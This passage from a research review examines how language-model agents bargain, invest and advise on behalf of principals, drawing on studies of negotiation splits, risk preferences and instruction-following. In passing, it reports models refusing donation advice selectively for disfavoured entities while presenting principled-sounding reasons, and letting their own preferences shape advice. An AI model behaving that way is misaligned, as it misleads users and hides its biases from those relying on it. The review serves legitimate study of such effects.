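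The researchers did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have given better advice on other matters. Adding or removing friendly sentences in otherwise identical prompts would be a cleaner test. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) tried something similar in a game where one agent held some money and another asked for it. Rewriting the appeal changed what the asking agent wrote but left the outcomes equivalent. The holder had orders to keep as much as possible and lost nothing by refusing. In the competition, an impasse usually hurt both sides, which may be why friendliness could help there.

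### Prompts written to win

One entrant instructed an agent called "The Art of the Deal" to use ruthless tactics and to treat winning as the only thing that mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it (MIT Sloan, 2026), and it struggled to claim value. The prompt for "Therapist 2.0" began, "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist," but it also instructed the agent to extract as much value as possible, using whatever it learned by listening. This agent did well at reaching deals and claiming value, and it left a good impression on its counterparts.

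Therapist 2.0's prompt shows that its author used warmth as a tactic, though someone who read only the conversations might think the agent's principal was generous. The competition scored agents on the impression they left as well as on the value they claimed, the total value they created and how quickly they finished, so an entrant who cared only about the prize had good reason to make the agent pleasant.

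The overall winner, "NegoMate", told its agent to prepare before each negotiation by working out its role, how much each issue mattered and when to walk away. These instructions would help a principal pursue almost any goal, so they are evidence of the author's skill at instructing an agent but reveal very little about the author's tastes.

Entrants also changed their prompts after they saw their preliminary results. Among the 157 who submitted prompts in both rounds, average warmth fell and average dominance rose. Their characters presumably stayed the same, but their view of what would win changed. Many had assumed that a ruthless agent would do best, according to MIT Sloan, but the final results contradicted this. The preliminary results came from haggling over only the price of a table, so some entrants may have learned a lesson that did not carry over to contracts.

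## One bargaining task given to nine models

The negotiation competition kept the model fixed and varied the instructions. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Chen Liang and Fasheng Xu instead gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba the same supply-contract negotiation with a common set of instructions. They ran it 9,840 times, with some variations. To benchmark each result, they also computed how ideal bargainers would play.

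### The game and its benchmark

A seller makes a product for $30 a unit. The buyer can resell it for $60 but has to order before knowing how many customers will come, and unsold units are worth nothing. Demand averages 80 units in a strong market and 40 in a weak one. The buyer knows which market it faces, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a contract that sets a quantity and a total payment. If they never agree, both get nothing.

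An extra unit costs $30 and brings in $60 if it sells, so it is worth ordering if it has at least an even chance of selling. The best order is therefore 80 units in the strong market, for a surplus of about $2,161, and 40 in the weak one, for a surplus of about $961. The payment determines how the surplus is divided.

Delay is costly because each side has a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a profit of $100 is worth only $90 if the deal comes one round later. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 how these factors determine the split when neither side has private information. A proposer needs to offer only what the other side could get by waiting. Suppose both factors are 0.9 and the proposer keeps a share x. The responder could refuse, become the proposer and get x a round later, which is worth 0.9x now. So 1 − x = 0.9x, and x is about 53%. For unequal factors, *Information Bargaining* (2025)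 gives the first proposer's share as

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁ × δ₂)

where δ₁ is the proposer's factor and δ₂ the responder's. A proposer with a factor of 0.9 gets 94% from a responder with a factor of 0.4, who can't afford to wait.

Private information complicates this because a buyer with strong demand can gain by posing as one with weak demand. Liang and Xu therefore adapted a 2015 model by Qi Feng, Guoming Lai and Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, in which each side does its best given what it can infer from the other's offers.

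Each agent had instructions to maximise its own discounted profit and never to accept a loss. Its prompt also included both agents' discount factors. The instructed preference is therefore clearly for more money for one's own side, and sooner, with no preference for fairness.

### Each model against its own copy

In the main experiment, each model played both roles. The table shows the buyer's average share of the surplus and the percentage of agreements that lost money for one side.

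| Company | Model | Buyer's share | Loss-making agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 36.2% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.3% | 2.9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 1.7% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 20.0% |

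The buyer's share averages 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba. With Qwen3-Max on both sides, the buyer earned $1,405 on average and the seller $131, a little over $2 a unit. As in every other row, both sides had the same model, the same goal and, on average, the same patience, but an economist who saw only those contracts might conclude that the seller was desperate for a deal.

The Alibaba average covers a wide range, with Qwen2.5-14B much closer to Google's models than to Qwen3-Max. With only three models per company, what Liang and Xu call a provider's bargaining profile depends heavily on which models they tested.

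### When the flagships meet

When a model negotiates against itself, the result reflects both how it buys and how it sells. To separate the two, Liang and Xu paired the three companies' flagship models with each other in both roles, with 240 negotiations for each arrangement. The table gives the buyer's share, including the earlier results for each model against itself.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
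|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

When two companies' models swapped roles, the buyer's share of the surplus changed by 7 points for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max, 11 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, and 18 for Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max was the weakest seller whoever was buying, and kept 27% of the surplus on average against the other two.

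As a buyer, though, Qwen3-Max took the largest share from each of the three sellers, so it doesn't seem to be simply a poor negotiator. Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest in mixed pairings, where it averaged 67% as a buyer, compared with 60% for Qwen3-Max. But Gemini's average includes its negotiations with Qwen3-Max as the seller, the easiest opponent in the table, while Qwen3-Max's average covers only negotiations with the other two companies' models.

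Qwen3-Max therefore favours the buyer even when it works for the seller. GPT-5.2 leans towards the seller. It got the smallest share of any buyer against every seller, and it was a much tougher seller than Qwen3-Max. In Project Deal, Claude Haiku did worse than Opus in both roles, as one would expect from a weak bargainer. A model that leans towards one role can instead be an excellent delegate for a buyer and a bad one for a seller.

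Liang and Xu conclude that a model's bargaining power depends on its opponent. Still, each model's general tendencies as a seller or buyer explain most of the differences in this table. Adding a fixed effect for the seller to one for the buyer reproduces all nine figures to within three points.

These tendencies may not hold against every kind of opponent. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated businesses and bargained with six types of supplier. The share of the bargaining range they captured varied by 0.204 between models and by only 0.051 between supplier types, but a model's rank could move by as many as thirteen places depending on the supplier type.

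### Loss-making contracts

Even a lopsided split benefits both sides, but some agreements lost money for the buyer or the seller, which the prompt had forbidden. These made up 19.2% of agreements among each company's weakest models, 0.6% among the middle tier, and none among the flagships. When flagships from different companies negotiated, 3 of the 1,440 agreements were loss-making, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

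Most of these failures look like bad arithmetic. One buyer in a weak market offered $2,400 for 40 units and wrote that this left a small profit, but its expected revenue was $2,161. A seller offered 45 units for $900 and said that this covered its costs, which were $1,350. Liang and Xu note that an agent might also calculate correctly and ignore the rule, but these two seem to have miscalculated.

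Nearly all the loss-making agreements came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that don't reason at length before answering. The weakest Google model does reason, and its rate of such agreements was only 2.9%.

The splits grew more lopsided as the Qwen3 models improved, whereas errors of calculation should shrink. From the 14-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion one and then to Qwen3-Max, the rate of loss-making agreements fell from 5.4% to 1.7% to zero, while the buyer's share rose from 63% to 67% to 91%. Liang and Xu also varied how long GPT-5.2 reasoned. Longer reasoning led to quicker deals but had no statistically significant effect on the split.

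Greater competence still helps a model claim a larger share from a weaker model in the same family. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5-mini as both seller and buyer. The buyer's share was 35% when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini and 52% when they swapped roles.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar advantage across models from different companies. They had nine older models haggle over cars, electronics and property, and the stronger models generally got better prices both as buyers and as sellers. The seller's model affected the price more than the buyer's did. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, while changing the seller's model against a GPT-3.5 buyer moved it by up to 14.9.

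Their models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, so large differences in ability may have hidden any leaning towards one role. The Qwen models in that study showed no sign of favouring buyers. Qwen2.5-14B got a 5.1% discount from a DeepSeek-R1 seller, less than the 6.1% that DeepSeek-R1 got from a copy of itself, and it also conceded more as a seller. This fits the near-even split Liang and Xu found for the same model and is evidence against the idea that all Qwen models favour buyers.

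### The patience a firm has and the patience it announces

Liang and Xu distinguish a firm's economic patience, which is its real cost of delay, from its strategic patience, which is the discount factor it can choose for its agent's prompt. Judged by the discount factors in the prompts, the models lost about a third of the possible surplus, mostly because they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. But agents exchange offers in seconds, and a firm whose whole negotiation lasted a minute would hardly notice that delay.

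A firm can therefore gain by misstating its patience to its own agent, much as owners in strategic delegation theory gain by giving managers a goal other than profit. Liang and Xu tried discount factors of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for one side, kept the other side's at 0.9, and valued the results at the firm's real cost of delay.

Sellers whose real discount factor was 0.9 did best on average by announcing it truthfully, whichever of the nine models they used. Sellers whose real factor was 0.7 did better with seven of the nine by announcing 0.9. This is consistent with Rubinstein's formula, in which a party that seems more patient gets a larger share.

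Buyers with a real discount factor of 0.9 did best with five of the nine models by claiming to be less patient than they were, although under Rubinstein's formula this should reduce their share. By announcing 0.7, a buyer gained an average of $278 with GPT-4o-mini and $234 with GPT-5-mini. Liang and Xu attribute the gains to more frequent agreement, better terms or shorter bargaining, depending on the model. These buyers would be exploiting a quirk of the model bargaining for them, like a user who reports a false value because she knows how her agent will distort it.

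The average gains are probably somewhat too high. For each combination of model and conditions, the researchers ran 15 negotiations at each of three settings and picked the best setting after seeing the results, so chance variation biases the estimate upward. They also gave the other agent the altered factor as fact. A real firm would have to convince its counterpart that the number was true, and the counterpart might be misstating its own.

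### What patience explains

The models responded to announced patience, but much less than the benchmark does.

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in the benchmark | Buyer's share with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

An economist who used the benchmark to infer patience from the contracts would conclude that buyers with factors of 0.9 and 0.7 were about equally patient.

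Liang and Xu report that announced patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. The four factors they had varied and compared (patience, the model's capability tier, the strength of demand and who proposed first) together explained 15.4% of the variation across 1,998 profitable agreements. Patience explained 13.8%. Almost 85% of the variation therefore came from something else, such as differences between models in the same tier or randomness from one run to the next.

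The four factors did not include the company that made the model. Across all agreements, including the loss-making ones, the four patience settings account for about 10% of the variance in the buyer's share and the choice among the nine models for about 20%, by a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviation. So the 90% doesn't mean that patience matters more than the choice of model.

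The percentage also depends on the range of patience settings the experimenters chose. If they had used only the two middle settings in the table, patience would have explained almost nothing, because the buyer's average share barely differed between them. More extreme settings might have raised the percentage.

Both agents' prompts included the two factors and a formula for using them. The effect is therefore good evidence that models act on an explicit instruction about delay, but it doesn't show that a firm's real impatience unintentionally affects its deals. Part of the effect may also come from the opponent, which had the same numbers. The effect could be much smaller if only the buyer's agent had the buyer's factor.

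The agents' appeals to fairness may often have been a bargaining tactic. A language model classified the agents' turns and labelled 56% of them as combining a public appeal to fairness with purely self-interested private reasoning. No human checked those labels, so the figure is only suggestive. The pull towards an even split could still reflect a taste for fairness, and GPT-5.2's private reasoning does refer to fair splits.

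### Is a bargaining profile a preference?

Liang and Xu warn that the shares describe behaviour under their prompts, not bias independent of the prompt. The buyer's prompt included a section headed "your private advantage", and the seller's had one headed "your information disadvantage". Qwen3-Max may have taken these headings as cues to be bold as a buyer and timid as a seller. If so, its lean towards buyers would partly be a response to the instructions, and swapping or deleting the headings would reduce it.

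A preference about how to divide money should also stay the same when the task changes in ways that don't affect the money. Liang and Xu repeated the self-play negotiations with numerical offers only, so the agents could not argue, flatter or appeal to fairness. Qwen3-Max's buyer share stayed at 91%, and GPT-5.2's showed no detectable change, so their profiles don't depend on persuasive language.

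Without messages, other profiles changed. The buyer's share rose from 40% to 64% for GPT-4o-mini and from 42% to 51% for GPT-5-mini, and fell from 51% to 46% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 54% to 50% for Gemini-3-Pro. Averaging the figures for each company's three models gives 67% for Alibaba, which remains highest, 52% for OpenAI and 46% for Google. This reverses the order of OpenAI and Google, although Liang and Xu say that the order of the companies persists. The stable profiles in this test are those of particular models, not companies.

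Removing all mention of patience from the prompts had less effect on the order. The buyer's share was then 40% for OpenAI, 49% for Google and 73% for Alibaba, and the negotiations took longer. This suggests that the models show these profiles by default, even when the instruction doesn't mention delay.

A stable default could still be a rule of thumb about prices rather than a preference about how the surplus is split. In their private reasoning and offers, Qwen3-Max sellers tended to respond passively with prices slightly above cost. A model that treats a small markup as the normal price would take most of the surplus as a buyer and give most of it away as a seller, even if it had no preference about which side does well. When the prompt made strong demand more likely, OpenAI and Google sellers claimed a larger share, as they should, but Qwen sellers did not. For an agent told to maximise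 its own profit, that looks more like a mistake than a preference.

Changing the size of the surplus helps show whether a model is following a rule about prices or prefers a certain split. Liang and Xu doubled the retail price to $120 in tests of OpenAI's models. The buyer's share of the surplus stayed near 40% for GPT-5.2, but rose to 50% for GPT-5-mini and 67% for GPT-4o-mini. The average for OpenAI's models rose from 40% to 53%, so their apparent lean towards sellers disappeared with the larger surplus.

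A simpler game produced a similar reversal. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), models bargained against their own copies over a single item while the gap between the buyer's and seller's values grew from 10 to 90. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, sellers did better when the gap was small and buyers did better once it exceeded about 50. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the change came at about 65. A seller's preferences wouldn't have to change to produce this pattern. If it always settled for 25 more than its cost, it would get more than half of any gap below 50 and less than half of any larger one. In the experiments, opening prices also clustered at round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost the seller.

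Training can change how a model divides the surplus. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of negotiation. This roughly doubled the share of the surplus the models won, but they reached fewer deals. A second stage of training, which rewarded results against a fixed opponent, restored many of the deals but reversed some of the gain in share. A model's bargaining profile can therefore result from training even if the developer didn't intend it and the user doesn't want it.

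A trained disposition is the most likely explanation for Qwen3-Max's behavior, although the headings in the prompts may have strengthened it. Liang and Xu raised the retail price only for OpenAI's models, so it is unclear whether Qwen3-Max has a preference about shares or a habit about prices. If it kept selling to its own copy at about $2 above cost when the retail price was $120, the buyer's share would rise to about 97%. If it preferred a particular split, the price would rise and the buyer's share would stay near 91%.

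## Investment choices when the instruction is silent or contradicts training

The agents in Liang and Xu's negotiations were told to maximise profit. An investor who asks an agent to pick a fund often doesn't say how much expected return she would give up for less risk, though this is just as important. Buchanan and Foster measured what their twelve models do when the instruction omits this preference.

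In each question, a model chose between two portfolios described only by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns spread around their average. For example, one portfolio had an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other had 12% and 20%. The instructions were to choose "the portfolio you prefer" and reply with A or B only.

This question asks what the model would want for its own portfolio and mentions no user. The answers therefore show the model's default, and it might choose differently for a retired teacher. In June 2026, the researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, and five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main experiment, none of the models reasoned before answering.

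### From output scores to random utility

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and draws the next token at random, with higher scores more likely to win. If u_i is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / (sum of exp(u_j/τ) over all tokens j)

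Economists use the same formula for people. In a *random utility model*, a person always picks the option with the highest utility, but each option's utility has a random part:

U_i = u_i + τ × ε_i

Each ε_i is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

Two options are enough to show why the formulas agree. Let d = (u_A − u_B)/τ. Option A wins if ε_B is below ε_A + d. If ε_A happens to equal e, the chance of this is exp(−exp(−e − d)). To average over all values of e, multiply by the Gumbel density, exp(−e) × exp(−exp(−e)), and integrate. Writing t for exp(−e) turns the integral into

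∫ exp(−t × (1 + exp(−d))) dt, from 0 to infinity, = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

This is the probability that the first formula gives to A against B. Each further option adds one more exponential term to the sum.

Economists who study people have to assume a distribution for the random part, which stands for whatever they can't observe. In a language model, the random part comes from a known sampling rule. A researcher can read an open-weight model's scores directly, but for a closed model, Buchanan and Foster had to ask the same question many times and estimate the score differences from the answers.

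### Why the formula proves no preference

This random utility formula fits any set of positive probabilities for the answers to a single question, because we can set u_i to τ × log P(i). A model that answers A nine times out of ten because A comes first has "utilities" in this sense, just like a model that weighs return against risk. Afriat's theorem, by contrast, rules out some lists of purchases.

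The formula also holds separately for each question, so the scores could follow one pattern in one question and a different pattern in the next. A preference requires more. The same portfolio has to keep its value when the options swap places or another option joins them. Buchanan and Foster therefore add an assumption:

score = κ × V + a constant that all options in the question share

V is the portfolio's value, and κ, which is the same for every question, measures how strongly differences in value affect the answer. Whether a model has a stable preference depends on whether its choices fit this assumption, which has to be tested.

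### A 5% portfolio against a 12% portfolio

A simple way to value a portfolio is to subtract k times its variance, the square of the standard deviation, from its expected return. With returns in percent, the safer portfolio in the example is worth 5 − 100k and the riskier one 12 − 400k. An investor is indifferent between them at k = 7/300 (or 7/3 if returns are written as decimals).

Buchanan and Foster use a slightly different form, in which a return of x has a utility of x − βx². The average of x² is the variance plus the square of the mean, so a portfolio with mean μ and standard deviation σ is worth

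V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

The safer portfolio is now worth 5 − 125β and the riskier one 12 − 544β. The two values are equal when β = 7/419, or about 0.0167. An investor with a higher β chooses the safer portfolio, while one with a β of zero considers only expected return.

The table gives each model's estimated β and its chance of choosing the riskier portfolio in this example. That chance is calculated from the published estimates, with the effect of position removed. The last two columns are consistency scores, where 1 is perfect.

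| Model | β | Chance of choosing 12% with 20% | Identical portfolios | Worse option added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 55% | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 53% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 72% | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 69% | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | over 99% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
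| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 89% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 93% | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | over 99% | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 97% | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 86% | 0.01 | 0.64 |

Every estimate of β is positive, so all twelve models are risk-averse by this measure. But they would all lean towards the riskier portfolio here, because every estimate is below 0.0167. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell them from models that ignore risk.

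A choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% would reveal more, since indifference then falls at about 0.0057. The four most cautious models would lean towards the safer portfolio and the other eight towards the riskier one. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini would lean in opposite directions, as would the two Llama models and the two Gemma models. A principal therefore could not tell which way a model leans from the company that made it, although Buchanan and Foster stress differences between AI companies.

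Ministral 3 and Llama 3.1 (8B) would choose almost at random in the first example because their κ is low. They may have only a weak preference between the options, or they may read the numbers badly. β and κ don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Tests the models passed and failed

When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models favoured it every time. They also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. Eleven models ranked at least 95% of the relevant sets of three portfolios consistently, and Claude 4.5 Haiku ranked 86% consistently. When the researchers improved a portfolio step by step, the models' preference shifted smoothly from the alternative to the improved one.

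The failures came from features that should not matter. Shown two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve models almost always picked the same label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is harmless because the portfolios are the same, but position also decided some choices between different portfolios. When they showed the open-weight models each pair in both orders, no model picked the same position both times in the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was plainly better. Models did so in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that the fitted utility function rated as equal. Position therefore has the most influence when the answer depends on taste and the principal has said nothing. A fund company that controls the order of a list could win some of these choices without improving its fund.

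Adding a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than both of the others also changed the odds of models choosing one of the original two over the other. A score of 0.5 in the last column of the table means that these odds tripled or fell to a third.

These scores partly measure how decisive a model is. If an extra option disturbs a portfolio's value by a given amount, the odds change more when κ is high. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of one model to have the same risk attitude but a κ of 1, 2 or 4, and the copies scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively. Llama 3.1 (8B) may therefore have the best score in the table partly because its choices are close to random.

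Rewording the question changed some models' risk attitudes. When the researchers listed the options in a compact format, β fell from 0.011 to 0.004 for Ministral 3, which had leaned toward the 5% portfolio but now preferred the 10% one. For Llama 3.1 (8B), β fell from 0.009 to 0.0002, which is close to ignoring risk. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.004 and 0.005 in all three wordings they tried, so its caution looks like a trained disposition, at least for questions of this kind. With Llama, how cautiously the model invested for a principal would depend on how the question was laid out.

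### Training a chosen risk attitude into a model

A principal can change a model's default preferences by training it. Buchanan and Foster did this with Llama 3.1 (8B). For each pair of portfolios, A and B, they calculated how strongly an investor with a chosen β would prefer one to the other, then adjusted the model's weights until its scores for A and B differed by that amount. They also penalised the model for favouring an option because of its position or for reacting to a worse third option.

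One trained copy had a target β of 0.0001 and another had a target of 0.0045. On portfolio pairs not seen in training, their measured values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper reports that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but its standard errors put both slightly outside. The differences are too small to matter to an investor. The trained copies also treated identical portfolios almost equally, and the copy with the lower β had the best score of any model when a worse option was added.

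With such a model, a trained disposition can serve the principal better than an instruction would. If the principal chose the training target, the delegate's caution reflects the principal's own preference, even when the instruction never mentions risk. The same purchases would reflect the vendor's decision if the vendor chose the target, and an observer can't tell from the purchases who chose it. The tests covered only portfolios, so they don't show whether the trained attitude would carry over to other decisions, such as auction bids.

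### Instructions that oppose a trained personality

Most principals use a model that someone else trained and can only instruct it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, tested what happens when instructions contradict training. They trained two versions of each of four open models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 12,159 pairs of contrasting answers. One version learned to favour what the Myers–Briggs personality test calls "Thinking" (logic and consistency), and the other learned to favour "Feeling" (empathy and personal values). Scores on tests of reading, science and arithmetic barely changed, so a loss of basic ability is unlikely to explain the changes in behaviour. The researchers then told each trained model to decide in the opposite way to its training.

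The researchers made 138 comparisons across 18 tasks, including lotteries, stock trades and bargaining. They classed the trained tendency as reversed if the trained model differed from the original model in the opposite direction to its training, and as retained otherwise. By this rule, the tendency was retained in 102 comparisons (74%) and reversed in 36 (26%).

The 102 include about 25 cases, by a count from the published tables, where the training had changed nothing. Among the other 113 or so, the tendency reversed in just under a third and kept its direction in about two thirds. In two cases it vanished, and the model behaved exactly as it had before training.

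A trained tendency can persist even when an instruction reverses the model's choices. Training Llama 3.1 (8B) towards Feeling raised its share of riskier lottery choices from 49% to 70%. An instruction to use logic then lowered the share to 46%, which counts as a reversal. But the same instruction lowered the untrained model's share to 30%, so the training still added 16 percentage points, as it would if the model blended training and instruction. In Llama 3.2 (3B), the same training and instruction left only about 1 point of the trained tendency.

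Comparing trained and untrained models under the same instruction is a better test of whether a trained tendency persists. On that test, the tendency kept its direction in about 90 of the 113 cases, though many of the differences were small. In the rest, it disappeared about as often as it reversed.

The lotteries had the highest rate of reversal, at five of eight comparisons, but the two prompts were not real opposites on risk. Llama 3.2 (3B) took the riskier lottery in 54% of cases without a personality prompt, and in 23% both when told to use logic and when told to use empathy. Neither prompt mentioned risk. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a trained risk attitude would survive an explicit instruction to be bold or careful.

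Training and instruction can also have a much larger effect together than either has alone. In a bargaining task built from online classified ads, the original Llama 3.2 (3B) walked away from 0.2% of buyers' offers. Feeling training raised this to 1.2%, and a Thinking instruction without the training raised it to 1.7%. Together they raised it to 24%. No weighted average of the two separate results could give that figure, and a principal who had tested each separately would not have expected it.

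An instruction may register inside a model without changing its choices. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four open models play 144 simple two-player games, sometimes with an instruction to be risk-averse, selfish or averse to inequality. They could identify the instruction almost perfectly from the models' internal activity, but it changed choices only in some cases, depending on the instruction and the model. A test of whether the instruction registered would therefore miss a failure to act on it. The internal signal also doesn't prove that a model understood what "risk-averse" should mean in a game, because it may reflect only the instruction's wording.

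### When measured preferences predict other behaviour

A model's measured default matters to a principal mainly if it predicts what the model will do elsewhere. Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), using preferences over 72 entities to which a user might donate. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between every pair of entities and to rank half of them directly. The two methods gave closely matching rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

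In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models where a user should donate. Nobody told the models to follow their own preferences, but their advice correlated strongly with those preferences. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.98 when the user was deciding between two entities and 0.80 to 0.91 when the models divided $100,000 among 36 entities. All five models also refused more often to give advice involving entities they ranked low.

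The models' reasons for refusing also varied with the entity. Three of them nearly always called the donation a personal decision when they refused to advise on donating to the entities they ranked highest. For the entities they ranked lowest, they gave this reason only 51% to 61% of the time and more often cited neutrality. A user who read only one refusal would take it as a matter of principle and could not notice the pattern.

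The preferences had much less effect when the task had a correct answer. The researchers gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one tended to do worse for them, and two showed no relationship. The gap was less than one percentage point even in the model with the strongest relationship. In longer tasks, which involved looking up information or solving security puzzles, Slama and colleagues found no effect in any model.

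This suggests that a model's own preferences fill gaps in an instruction more readily than they override it. This contrast may be somewhat overstated, though. The donation question closely resembled the preference question and included a remark that the choice was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own tastes. In the longer tasks, the researchers compared only each model's five most and five least preferred entities, and acknowledge that they could have missed small effects. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task that earned a donation did depend on who would receive the donation.

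### Estimating tastes and errors together

A model that departs from its instruction may have different preferences from the ones it was given, or it may be bad at acting on the given ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates both at once. Three models played three games against a scripted partner. In one, each player receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to contribute to a common project. A contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. Contributions may also help or harm the environment.

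The researchers told each model what to care about, using 24 combinations of its own money, its partner's money, equality and the environment. They also told it the rule its partner followed, so that a wrong guess about the partner would not be mistaken for a preference.

Their statistical model gives each player a utility function with a weight on each of these goals. It also allows for five imperfections: choosing inconsistently, discounting later rounds, planning only one round ahead, repeating the previous move, and occasionally choosing at random. A player that contributes little early in the game may put little weight on its partner's money, or it may fail to see how its partner will respond later. The last round helps separate these explanations because there is nothing left to plan for.

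Abels and colleagues then predicted choices in situations they had left out of the estimation. Estimating tastes and errors together predicted these choices better than assuming that the model had exactly the instructed tastes and made errors, so errors alone don't explain the departures from the instructions. It also predicted them better than estimating tastes while assuming almost no errors, so tastes alone don't explain the choices either.

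The models followed extreme instructions better than moderate ones. The estimated weight on money averaged 0.47 across the games when the instructed weight was a third and 0.48 when it was a half, so a principal's choice between the two hardly affected the result. Instructions to care only about the environment produced a weight of 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but 0.42 in a game about using up a shared resource.

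In the resource game, the models gave the environment less weight on average than they were instructed to, so a user who knew this would have a reason to exaggerate her concern for it. The agent's choices might then be closer to her real preference than her instructions were.

Without instructions about what to value, the models valued their partner's money about as much as their own when dividing money in one-off choices, but gave it almost no weight in games. The gap persisted in the last round, where difficulty with planning can't explain it. When the models had such instructions, the weights estimated from one game generally tracked those from other games more closely than the weights from one-off choices did, especially for money and the environment. A risk attitude measured in isolated portfolio questions might likewise fail to predict how the same model bargains or bids.

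Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish a unique split between preferences and decision-making, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. The split depends partly on which goals the utility function includes and on a starting assumption that favours near-perfect play. If a model liked round numbers, for example, the method would have to treat that as an error or attribute it to one of the included goals.

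Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model to estimate the probability of each outcome as well as make a choice. The estimates can narrow the possible explanations for the choice. For example, they distinguish a model that turns down an investment because it overestimates the chance of a crash from one that estimates the chance correctly but puts more weight on avoiding one.

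Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of adding the expected payoffs to a set of lotteries without changing the lotteries themselves. In Llama 3.1 (8B), this changed 82.5% of the Thinking version's choices and 50% of the Feeling version's. If the original choices had reflected a settled attitude to risk, the added figures should have made little difference, because the model could have calculated them itself. The models may also have taken the figures as a hint to choose by expected payoff, so some of the changes may not have corrected mistakes.

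### One-token answers and agents that reason

Buchanan and Foster's main estimates come from single-token answers, and Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, but many agents that invest or bid for people will reason at length before they act.

In one version of the experiment, Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing. All four remained risk-averse, but β fell by 45% for Llama 3.1 (8B) and 43% for Ministral 3, and rose by 24% for Gemma 2 and 27% for Qwen 3 (8B). Reasoning also increased the effect of an option's position in the list. Dividing the estimated position effect by κ expresses it as a return. For Llama 3.1 (8B), being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and 14 with it.

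These are small models that don't normally reason at length, so the result may not apply to models built to do so. GPT-5-mini reasoned before it bid in Shah and colleagues' first-price auctions and showed no caution, but its instruction to maximise expected profit already determined how it should treat risk. The portfolio question doesn't specify this. A model can correctly calculate that one portfolio adds seven points of expected return and doubles the standard deviation, but it can't choose a portfolio without assuming something about the investor.

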